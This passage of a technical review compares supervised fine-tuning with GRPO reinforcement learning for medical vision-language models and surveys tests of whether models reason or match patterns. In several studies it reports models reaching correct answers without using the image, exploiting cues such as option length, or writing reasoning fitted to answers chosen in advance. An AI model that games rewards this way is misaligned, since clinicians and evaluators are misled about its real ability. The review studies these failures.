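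The training runs on the teacher's data may also have been too short to show a benefit. They made one pass over the data, at a fifth of the learning rate that Ren and colleagues used, so they could have ended during the temporary drop.

The evidence on coverage is strongest where researchers changed coverage directly. Varying the instructions restored the model's ability to follow new ones, and the inconsistent test shows why. Hou and colleagues removed examples with rare solution methods. Correct responses on MMLU-Pro then used such methods 40 times, compared with 108 times when the examples were kept. They don't report how much this changed the overall score. Yu and colleagues warn that many findings about reasoning data are correlations. For example, longer reasoning often comes from a different teacher and has a different structure.

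### What survives of the slogan

The claim that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises mostly holds for answer-only data with fixed instructions. Fine-tuned models kept applying the old rule in both games tested by Chu and colleagues and both tested by Lin and colleagues. Training on varied instructions easily fixes this failure, but it did not enable the card-playing model to handle unfamiliar numbers. The main exception is Sokoban, where the labels were steps rather than answers alone.

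The claim that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises is wrong as a general rule when the fine-tuning data is written reasoning from one source. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on math reasoning alone and got large gains in programming and science. Such training can still fail if it stops too early, if the solutions skip steps or if the model is small. It can also leave a model dependent on the wording of its instructions.

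SFT on varied written reasoning has matched RL in the text-only experiments that tried it, but the best data usually came from RL-trained models. Lin and colleagues used one to write their examples, and in Hou and colleagues' study, the mixtures that matched RL drew at least half their data from RL-trained models. Ren and colleagues found that an outside teacher, DeepSeek-R1, worked about as well as their usual one, but it had also learned to reason through RL. A developer can often avoid running RL on a particular model, but probably only because someone has already run it on another.

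## What happened when medical image models were trained both ways?

Results from card games and math problems may not hold for medical scans. The best-known tests on scans are MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1, whose developers blame SFT for the weak reasoning of medical models. Both models started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a general vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Both were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and both papers compared the result with a version trained with SFT.

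### One group of six responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and applied it to math problems. As with the croup question, the model writes a group of responses (six for MedVLM-R1), a program rewards each one, and training favors those that score above the group's average. A response's score relative to its group is its *advantage*, $A_i$, which is the same for every token in the response.

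Training keeps each update small in two ways. It limits how much a single round can change a response's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from its starting version.

For one response, the quantity that training tries to increase is

$$\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D$$

Here $w_i$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one, $D$ measures the drift from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drift. "Clip" means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, raising a good response's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain.

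In MedVLM-R1, a response earned 1 point if the reasoning and the answer were each between the right markers, with nothing outside them. It earned another point if the answer was exactly the correct letter, or half a point if the answer was right but had extra words around it.

Suppose all six responses have the right layout and two of them give the correct letter. The rewards are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with an average of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The advantages are

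$$\frac{2-1.33}{0.47}\approx+1.41\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-1.33}{0.47}\approx-0.71$$

The content of the reasoning doesn't affect this calculation. If one of the two correct responses describes a fracture that isn't in the image, that description gets +1.41, like the rest of the response. If one of the other four contains a perfect description of the scan but ends in the wrong letter, the whole description gets −0.71. Over many groups, training reinforces accurate descriptions only if they appear more often in responses that end in the right letter.

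The model can learn even from a group with no correct answers. If three of six wrong responses have the right layout, they get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so training makes those three more probable.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step, but MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1 used the version that scores only the whole response. Scoring only the whole response is still common. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), for example, a response earns 1 point for having one reasoning block, 1 for having one answer block, and 2 for the correct answer.

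### Six hundred MRI questions

Pan and colleagues trained MedVLM-R1 on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. Training took about four hours on two graphics processors. They then tested it on 900 new questions, 300 each on MRI, CT and X-ray images.

| Model | MRI | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.00% | 30.25% | 26.00% |
| Untrained | 61.67% | 50.67% | 53.00% |
| SFT on MRI answers | 94.00% | 54.33% | 34.00% |
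| GRPO on MRI answers | 95.33% | 70.33% | 69.00% |

On MRI, the two trained models differed by four questions out of 300. On X-rays, the gap was 35 points, too large to be explained by the chance selection of 300 questions. SFT made the model 19 points worse on X-rays than before training. On CT, though, the SFT model did slightly better than it had before training, so "memorization" by itself doesn't explain the pattern.

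Some of the GRPO model's lead could come from its prompt, since it had instructions to think first while the other two models had to reply with a single letter. To measure the prompt's effect, Pan and colleagues would have needed to give the untrained model the thinking prompt and train a GRPO model that answered directly.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the written reasoning. Besides the spine question that the model answered by elimination and the response that only announced an analysis, they discuss a CT scan with the options gastritis, arthritis, appendicitis and urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract). The model wrote that the image showed the abdomen and pelvis, and that stones in the pelvic organs are a consistent finding in urolithiasis. It correctly chose urolithiasis but never pointed to a stone in this image, and Pan and colleagues ask whether it had predicted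 the answer first and fitted an explanation to it afterward. They also report responses in which the model answered correctly but its reasoning could have led to a different answer. All of these responses would earn the full 2 points if they had the right layout.

### The model that was not allowed to think

Lai and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with about 89,000 questions covering eight types of medical image, including CT, ultrasound, skin photographs and microscope slides. They trained a separate Med-R1 model on each type and tested each model on all eight. They did the same with five types of question, such as identifying anatomy or diagnosing disease. They also trained the No-Thinking variant, which outputs only the answer letter.

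| Training | Image types, all tests | Image types, unfamiliar only | Question types, all tests | Question types, unfamiliar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.11% | – | 42.58% | – |
| SFT | 54.07% | – | 63.39% | – |
| GRPO with reasoning | 69.91% | 66.1% | 74.64% | 69.5% |
| GRPO without reasoning | 72.49% | 68.8% | 75.22% | 69.5% |

The "all tests" averages come from the paper. They include tests on the same type of image or question that a model had trained on, where the GRPO models mostly scored above 90%. The paper's full tables give enough detail to exclude those tests for GRPO, but not for SFT. With them excluded, the model that wrote no reasoning still leads the one that wrote reasoning by almost three points on unfamiliar types of image, while the two are level on unfamiliar types of question.

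Lai and colleagues say the No-Thinking variant was consistently better across image types. When trained on one image type and tested on another, it did better in 42 of the 56 pairings, worse in 13, and the same in one. Most of its losses were small, but on ultrasound it was often several points behind.

So better generalization need not come from written reasoning. SFT and the No-Thinking variant learned from the same kind of answer labels, and neither learned to write out steps, yet their averages across image types are 18 points apart. Exposure to a wider range of solutions can't explain reinforcement learning's advantage here, because a one-letter response contains no solution method. GRPO's smaller, more conservative updates remain a plausible explanation.

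Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer this style of question reliably, not from learning more medicine. The untrained model correctly identified the type of image (X-ray, MRI and so on) only 60% of the time. After GRPO on any of the other kinds of question, it did so at least 97% of the time. Questions about grading lesions are unlikely to teach a model what an MRI scan looks like, so it could probably tell the images apart before training.

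Lai and colleagues suggest that the reasoning did not help because nobody had taught the model to reason about medical images, so it fell back on habits from its general training. Its responses also became shorter as training went on. Two published examples support the explanation about habits. Given a mammogram, Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1 began with the same 21-word sentence, which identified the image as a mammogram and explained what mammograms are for. Different teams had trained the two models on different data, so the sentence most likely came from the base model that both teams started with.

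A sentence like that is true but does little to justify an answer. In another of Lai and colleagues' examples, the options for an abdominal CT scan were pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis and osteoporosis. The model wrote that the abnormality was not immediately clear, then that a large dense mass could suggest urolithiasis, which it chose. The paper presents this as accurate detection. But pneumonia affects the lungs and sinusitis the sinuses, so a model could rule out both just by recognizing that the scan showed the abdomen.

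In *MedReason-R1* (2025), other researchers later tested both models on questions about CT scans, with and without written reasoning. MedVLM-R1 scored 21.0% with reasoning and 20.3% without, and Med-R1 scored 24.3% and 24.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without this training, scored 22.4% and 23.9%. Reasoning made almost no difference, and neither medical model was clearly better than the general one.

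### The same contest on other data

GRPO also outperformed SFT elsewhere. In *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained the same 2-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from PMC-VQA, a collection based on figures in medical papers. They tried several rewards and automatically scored the quality of the written reasoning.

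| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning score | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.29% | – | – |
| SFT, all weights | 52.00% | – | – |
| GRPO | 58.04% | 7.66 | 66 |
| GRPO, plus a reward for coherent reasoning | 59.86% | 8.07 | 64 |
| GRPO, plus rewards for coherence and length | 50.17% | 9.42 | 338 |
| Dr. GRPO | 61.09% | 4.17 | 76 |

For the coherence reward, a medical language model checked whether the reasoning was medically sound. This helped a little. Adding a reward for length made the model being trained write five times as much and lowered its accuracy by almost ten points.

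Dr. GRPO changes how the update is calculated but leaves the reward unchanged. Standard GRPO averages the update over a response's tokens, so longer wrong responses receive a smaller penalty per token. With an advantage of −0.71, the penalty is 0.014 per token for a 50-token response but only 0.0036 for a 200-token one. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging and also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

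The most accurate model in the table has the lowest reasoning score, and the least accurate GRPO model has the highest. The score may favor long text, but nobody could have used it to pick the best model. Zhu and colleagues also saw models stop writing a chain of thought after SFT, as the newer models trained on chemistry questions did.

*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for text-only medical questions. The model's average accuracy on six sets of image questions fell from 53.5% to 43.8%. GRPO on the same questions, without the written reasoning, raised accuracy from 53.5% to 54.9%. The reasoning came from m23k, which had raised Llama's accuracy on text questions in the comparison by Thapa and colleagues. The same kind of training data can therefore help a text model and harm a vision-language model.

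However, the learning rate was 100 times higher for SFT than for GRPO, so SFT had much more opportunity to overwrite what the model had learned about images. The gain from GRPO was also only 1.4 points, and GRPO on questions with images gained even less than GRPO on text. Huang and colleagues point to the quality of the image questions, which GPT-3.5 generated, but the tests may also depend less on the images than they should.

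Reinforcement learning also helps newer models less on questions unlike those in training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-4B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 66.6% on questions like those in training, and from 41.4% to 43.5% on out-of-distribution questions. A version with 8 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. These gains are much smaller than those on MedVLM-R1's CT and X-ray questions.

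### What a model can do in sixteen tries

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate without teaching it anything new, if the model already gives the right answer some of the time. Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, looked for this by comparing two measures. *Accuracy@1* is the share of questions that the model gets right with its single most likely response. *Pass@K* is the share that it gets right at least once in K random attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, then for one question

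$$\text{Pass@}K=1-(1-p)^K$$

A large gap between the two would mean that the model can produce the right answer but doesn't do so reliably.

Jeddi and colleagues turned MedMNIST, a collection of 12 image classification tasks, into multiple-choice questions. They used these to compare the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two medical models released by others. OctoMed was trained with a large amount of medical SFT, and QoQ-Med was trained with reinforcement learning. OctoMed had higher accuracy and Pass@K than the original model. QoQ-Med often had a lower Pass@K and was not consistently more accurate. The researchers conclude that SFT widens the range of problems a model can solve, while reinforcement learning mainly improves its choice among answers it could already give.

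Pass@K is a poor guide to ability on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a Pass@16 of 99%, because it almost always gets at least one of sixteen attempts right. A model that always gives the same answer to a question, and is right on 90% of questions, has a Pass@16 of only 90%. A fall in Pass@K may therefore mean only that the model has become more consistent.

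The accuracy figures are better evidence. Averaged over the 12 tasks, Accuracy@1 was 24% for the untrained model, 45% for OctoMed and 25% for QoQ-Med. The blood cell task suggests that SFT helped the model use information it was already extracting from the images. Jeddi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. The classifier identified 96% of the blood cells correctly with the untrained model's encoder and 96% with OctoMed's. But when the models themselves were asked to choose the cell type, the untrained model was right only 13% of the time, compared with 76% for OctoMed.

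The untrained model therefore already contained the information, and SFT evidently taught it to connect what the encoder picked up with the names of the cells. This is a useful skill for a medical model, though it is neither clinical reasoning nor a shortcut. QoQ-Med, which scored 14%, had not learned it.

OctoMed and QoQ-Med differ in their training data as well as their training method, so Jeddi and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning themselves. They trained on one task at a time, starting from both the untrained model and OctoMed. Accuracy improved on the training task and often on closely related tasks, such as the same organs in a different view, but hardly changed on a different type of image.

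This conflicts with Med-R1, where training on one type of image greatly improved results on the others. The most likely reason is that Med-R1's training and test questions came from one collection and often had the same form across image types, so a model could benefit from learning how to answer them. In MedMNIST, moving from retinal scans to tissue slides changes all the answer options.

Jeddi and colleagues therefore recommend SFT until the model gives the right answer reasonably often, then reinforcement learning. After they trained OctoMed with GRPO on 8,000 questions, its average on six sets of medical image questions rose from 62.2% to 64.9%.

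### X-rays from two hospitals

The same method worked less well for chest X-rays. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained models to list all the findings in an X-ray from a fixed set of 14 labels, including "pneumonia", "support devices" and "no finding". They began with SFT on 2,000 examples, using four kinds of target. One contained only the labels, and the other three added reasoning written by Gemini 2.5, which was given the correct labels first.

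The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true labels that it finds. *Micro-F1* pools all the labels, so common findings affect it most, while *macro-F1* gives each label equal weight.

| Training target | MedGemma-4B, micro | MedGemma-4B, macro | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, micro | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.461 | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.080 |
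| Short free reasoning | 0.415 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
| Radiologist-style narrative | 0.376 | 0.180 | 0.264 | 0.075 |
| Fixed 12-step analysis | 0.293 | 0.139 | 0.371 | 0.208 |

The 12-step analysis was the worst fine-tuning target for MedGemma, which already had medical training, and the best for Qwen, which had none. Berger and colleagues suggest that a general model needs the steps to guide it through the image, while a medical model has already learned what to look for. With only two models, this is a hypothesis. When prompted for a narrative, MedGemma scored 0.524 and 0.270 before fine-tuning, higher than any of its fine-tuned versions.

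The researchers then applied GRPO to the MedGemma version trained on short free reasoning, and called the result ChexReason. The simpler of their two rewards was the overlap between the predicted and true labels. If the X-ray shows edema and a fracture and the model lists edema and pneumonia, one of the three distinct labels matches, so the reward is 1/3. A response also lost some reward if it was too short, but the content of its reasoning did not affect the reward.

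The researchers tested the models on about 500 X-rays from each of two sources. The Stanford images, from the CheXpert collection, have the same 14 labels as the training data. The images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were labeled by a different method, and only nine labels match.

| Model | Stanford, 14 labels | Stanford, the nine shared labels | NIH, the nine shared labels |
|---|---|---|---|
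| MedGemma, untrained | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

(All figures are macro-F1. The middle column averages the paper's scores for the individual labels.)

Berger and colleagues emphasize the first and last columns, where GRPO raised the Stanford score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. A developer who looked only at Stanford would have chosen the model that did worse at NIH. NVIDIA's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which was trained on far more data, scored 0.755 on Stanford but only 0.297 on NIH. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning itself causes the poor NIH results, at least in small models.

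The middle column weakens that argument, because GRPO raised the Stanford score by only 4% on the nine labels that both tests share. Most of the 23% came from labels that the NIH test doesn't include, especially "lung opacity", which rose from 0.161 to 0.743. The two hospitals also assign labels differently, so some of the loss may come from a change in what counts as pneumonia rather than from worse reading of the X-rays. With about 500 images, the scores for rare findings depend on a handful of patients.

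The fall at NIH is still a warning, because training rewarded agreement with one hospital's labels and the improvement did not carry over to another's. SFT on written reasoning gave the best NIH score of the three, the opposite of what MedVLM-R1 and Med-R1 would lead us to expect. But it also gave the worst Stanford score, so the experiment doesn't establish that either method generalizes better.

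### Right answers with the wrong picture

None of these rewards checks whether the model used the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested the models that Huang and colleagues had released on the same 400 questions, asking each question with the correct image, a blank one and a mismatched one. They counted how often the answer changed when the mismatched image replaced the correct one.

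| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with mismatched image | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| GRPO on text questions | 56.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| GRPO on image questions | 58.8% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

After GRPO on image questions, the model was slightly more accurate, but its answers depended less on which image it saw. This was clearest on PMC-VQA, the source of its training questions, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the correct image and from 25% to 44% with the wrong one. Most of what it had learned about these questions therefore worked without the correct image. A reward for the correct letter encourages the model to rely less on the image whenever the wording of a question gives the answer away.

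Zafar and colleagues go further and say that 60.2% of this model's answers ignore the image entirely. That doesn't follow, because many of the questions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the liver is normal. A model that used the images would correctly answer yes for two different scans of healthy livers. The comparison with the untrained model avoids this problem because both models answered the same questions about the same images.

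The accuracy gain is only nine questions out of 400. In a follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) report that the gain is not statistically significant. The follow-up gives the same results for the mismatched images but describes those images as scrambled versions of the correct image, whereas the first paper describes them as different images from the same test set. A scrambled scan may keep some useful texture, so the difference affects how the figures should be interpreted.

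The follow-up also tested the models without images. The model trained on image questions scored 54.8%, only four points less than with the correct image, while the untrained model scored 34.5%. Part of the gap between the models may come from the trained model being more likely to attempt an answer, because the gap was much smaller with a blank image (46.3% against 43.5%). Even so, the trained model answered more than half of the questions correctly without the images, so it had learned a lot from the wording.

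The written reasoning gave little sign of this. The model trained on image questions described something it saw in 70% of its responses. In 61% of those responses, its answer stayed the same when the image changed, compared with 54.5% for the untrained model. In one example, the models were asked to judge from a chest X-ray whether a liver was normal. The model trained on text questions wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but then described the liver's size and shape as normal. The model trained on image questions cited the same limitation and declined to judge. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a related weakness in general vision-language models, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy but could make the chain of thought less reliable.

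One remedy is to reward the model for using the image. In their follow-up, Zafar and colleagues trained a model called CORAL, giving it an extra half point whenever its answer changed after they swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, although some of the training data came from the same collections as the test questions. The share of questions that the model got wrong with the correct image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. But CORAL's answers changed in only 30% of cases when the researchers scrambled the image, compared with 48% for the untrained model. CORAL had learned to tell similar images apart, as the reward required, but it didn't depend more on the image in general.

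## How can one test whether a medical model reasons or matches patterns?

Swapping one scan for another tests whether a model's answer depends on the image. Testers can also change or remove other parts of an exam question that matter to anyone reasoning through the case, then check whether the model's answers change as they should.

Ordinary exam scores no longer reveal much about whether a medical model reasons. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models because scores have reached their ceiling, with the best model at 96.5% (*MedQA* page, April 2026). A model could get such a score by working through the cases, recognizing the right option when it appears, or remembering questions that have been online for years.

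These tests can't show which stage of training caused a failure. Developers usually combine pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, so showing that SFT caused a failure requires testing the same model before and after SFT.

### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the croup question, this would remove the steeple sign. A model that had worked out the case should notice that none of the remaining X-ray findings fits. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the altered questions. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

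| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's text and table disagree about which of the three models in the third row had which fall, so the table above gives only the range.)

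The two reasoning models, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering, lost 6 and 11 questions. The four standard models lost between 18 and 26. That is a large difference, although the models also differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-R1's fall is small enough to be uncertain. An exact version of the paper's significance test would put it below the usual 5% threshold only if no question at all had changed from wrong to right. (The paper's confidence limits are also all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from an earlier set of 74 questions.)

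Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the altered version may be harder. A model can answer the original with only a slight preference for the best of four options, while in the altered version it has to be confident that three options are all wrong. Of the 100 altered questions, 32 did not pass the clinician's check, which suggests this can be difficult.

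Models may also have learned that "none of the above" is usually a wrong answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong options that stood out for sweeping words such as "all", "none" and "only". Models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points, which suggests that they had been using such wording to rule options out. This is an exam shortcut, and we can infer little from it about how a model would handle an unusual patient.

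A simple control would be to replace a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers" and leave the correct one alone. If accuracy also fell on those questions, the format would be at least part of the cause. Bedi and colleagues report no human scores, so giving both versions to physicians would also help.

Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* includes Med-HALT-NOTA, another test with a "none of the above" option. More reasoning effort generally improved models' scores across the suite, but not on this test. This is some evidence against the idea that standard models fail such questions because they do too little reasoning.

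A model that passes this kind of test can reject plausible wrong answers even when the familiar right answer is not among the options. A failure is harder to interpret, because it could come from weak medical knowledge, a habit tied to exam wording, or too little confidence to reject every option.

### Taking all the options away

A newer experiment avoids the odd wording by removing the options. For *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models answered 2,576 exam questions twice, once with the options and once in their own words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free answer matched the official one. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

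Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If models had guessed blindly among four options whenever they couldn't answer unaided, their score with the options would have been

$$0.509+\frac{1-0.509}{4}\approx 0.632$$

Their actual score was 19 points higher, so the options helped them in some other way. They may have eliminated implausible options or recognized the right answer on seeing it. Both take some medical knowledge, but diagnosing a real patient doesn't involve choosing from four given options.

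The fall probably overstates the weakness, since some questions make little sense without options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", and nobody could guess which true statement the examiner meant. But the average fall was around 28 points on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases, so such questions can't explain most of it.

The largest falls were in the two medical models, MedGemma-4B (40.0 points) and MedGemma-27B (37.6). Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options, which would support the complaint about medical fine-tuning. But without options, the MedGemma models used only about 200 tokens per question, including the question itself, which averaged 82 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 1,000 and Qwen 3.7 Plus about 2,000. The MedGemma models can therefore have written very little reasoning, and that alone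 might account for their larger falls. The pattern also did not hold on MedBullets, where two general models fell furthest.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorized questions by giving each model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded for 26.8% of questions, and the weakest model for 9.3%. With the options visible, models averaged 88.4% on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, so familiarity adds little to the overall score of 82.3%. However, this test can miss memorized questions, because a model might remember the answer on seeing a question and still be unable to produce the question from its options.

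Some apparent failures come from flaws in the test. In the full study, all twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 of the 107. That is one model's opinion, but it means the last few points on these exams may not measure medical ability at all.

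### Changing the case so that the familiar answer is wrong

The tests above leave the patient's case unchanged, but *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. The test targets the *Einstellung effect*, in which a habitual way of solving problems keeps someone from seeing a better one.

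In one question, a patient with no brain takes a blood thinner. In exam questions, blood thinners often lead to a brain bleed, but this patient cannot have one. GPT-4o answered that a bleed was still possible because the patient's brainwave recording was abnormal. Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 gave the usual answer, to measure again, but suggested doing so with a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

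About half of the questions also included seeking more information as an option. This tests whether a model can hold off on the obvious treatment when it isn't yet justified. It might also reward a new shortcut, since a model that always chose that option could do well without judging whether it had enough information.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The medical models Medalpaca and Meditron scored close to zero, far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Their responses strayed from the question, so their scores measure format-following more than flexible reasoning.

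The researchers put each question to each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days. Models gave the same answer more consistently than their accuracy justified. A hospital therefore can't assume an answer is sound just because a model keeps repeating it.

The physicians scored 66%, which raises the possibility that some of the official answers were wrong. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of those 20 and consistently wrong on 40%. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made its answers inconsistent. But if the official answer were wrong, a capable model would more likely give the same "incorrect" answer every time, as happened with many of the 107 questions that Nananukul and Kejriwal's models all missed. Kim and colleagues also read through the eight questions that both the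 physicians and DeepSeek-R1 clearly missed and found no systematic flaw, which is better evidence that the questions were sound.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same test on a much larger group of 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They averaged 36.8%, compared with 78.4% on MedQA, so the trap questions remained much harder than ordinary exam questions for models in general. Because many of the 61 models are small, the average doesn't show how close the best ones now come to physicians.

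#### Pairs of nearly identical patients

A low score on trap questions could also mean that a model doesn't know the disease. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing each model on pairs of cases. The first case describes a patient. The second changes only the few findings that distinguish the correct diagnosis from its closest competitor, so that the competitor becomes the right answer. The test proposed earlier for croup, where drooling and a muffled voice replace the barking cough, works the same way. *MedEinst* uses 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases.

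The main measure counts only pairs in which the model got the original case right:

$$\text{trap rate}=\frac{\text{altered cases given the original diagnosis}}{\text{original cases diagnosed correctly}}$$

Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those 80, it repeats the old diagnosis 40 times, switches to the right one 30 times and gives some third answer 10 times. Its trap rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, because the rate excludes the 20 cases it didn't diagnose correctly in their original form.

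Across 17 models and systems, Chen and colleagues report high accuracy on the original cases but severe trap rates, even for the leading models. They found that GPT-5 overlooked the changed finding in more than 35% of its errors. In others, it mentioned the finding but analyzed it too little (43%) or explained it away (22%). They describe the last two figures as shares of the cases where GPT-5 mentioned the finding, but all three figures add up to about 100%, so the last two are probably shares of all its errors.

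Language models wrote the altered cases, and a panel of three models, including GPT-5, checked them. Because the models could have missed bad cases, four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%. That makes a high trap rate fairly strong evidence that a model relied on the overall resemblance between cases. A low rate would show that the model uses the findings that separate two diseases, at least for the pairs tested, but it might have learned a list of those findings without weighing evidence as a doctor would.

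#### New questions without traps

Researchers can also test models on unpublished questions. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on mARC-QA, developed a method for this called MedEvalArena in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Six leading models from late 2025 each wrote difficult exam questions, judged one another's questions, then answered the 300 that passed. A search of public question sets found no close matches.

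The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6%, and the six models together scored 94.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. The models' combined score was also generous, because it counted a question as correct if only three of the six got it right.

These results make it unlikely that leading models depend mainly on remembering published questions. They are weaker evidence of flexible reasoning, because new questions can still follow old patterns. The selection process may also have raised the scores. A question was kept only if at least four of the six models judged it valid after seeing the intended answer, and the same six models then took the exam. This probably removed questions whose intended answers most of the models would have rejected.

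### Taking the image away

One way to test a model on questions about scans is to withhold the scan. Wang and colleagues did this with 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images, drawn from six collections. They averaged the results over 13 configurations of openly available models, counting a model's thinking and non-thinking modes separately.

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
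|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score about 22%, so the models achieved nearly four-fifths of their improvement over guessing even when they had no image. Like the models that Zafar and colleagues tested after reinforcement learning, they can score high on image questions while relying heavily on text.

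High accuracy without images mainly shows that the questions can't establish whether a model reads scans well. The models may still use images when they have them. A written history often contains enough to suggest the diagnosis, and using it is good medicine.

A test-taker shouldn't be able to work out the answer from the options alone, so the result in the last row is more suspicious. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model to guess answers from the options and some information about their source and form, without the question or image. It answered 38% of questions correctly overall and 58% on one collection with five options per question. In the full set of questions, the correct option was the longest, or tied for longest, 35% of the time.

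To find out whether models use such cues, the researchers edited the options and tested the models on the original and edited versions of each question. Suppose the croup question's correct option were "steeple sign from narrowing below the vocal cords", while the others had only two or three words. An editor could expand "thumbprint sign" to "thumbprint sign from swelling of the epiglottis above the vocal cords". That option would still be wrong, but the correct answer would no longer be the longest.

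Across 306 pairs of this kind, accuracy fell by 6.58 points on average. Models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions more confusing, errors should have spread across all the wrong options. The added words may also have made some options more plausible, so length may not explain the whole effect. Rewriting options that stood out because of their prepositions or descriptions of location lowered accuracy by 4.77 points.

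The effect varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Lengthening the wrong options lowered the score of the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 by 10.7 points and that of MedGemma-27B by 9.3. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Stronger models seem to rely less on option length as a cue.

#### How the researchers built the repaired set

The researchers then built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions in which shortcuts should be less useful. They started with 4,432 questions from three of the collections and scored each for difficulty and how much it depended on the image. They removed questions with known shortcuts or repaired them, using GPT-5.4 to propose small edits that kept the correct answer. They also removed questions in which a visible device, such as an implant or tube, revealed the answer. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited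 options from the wider study, judged 142 fully valid and had minor concerns about the other eight.

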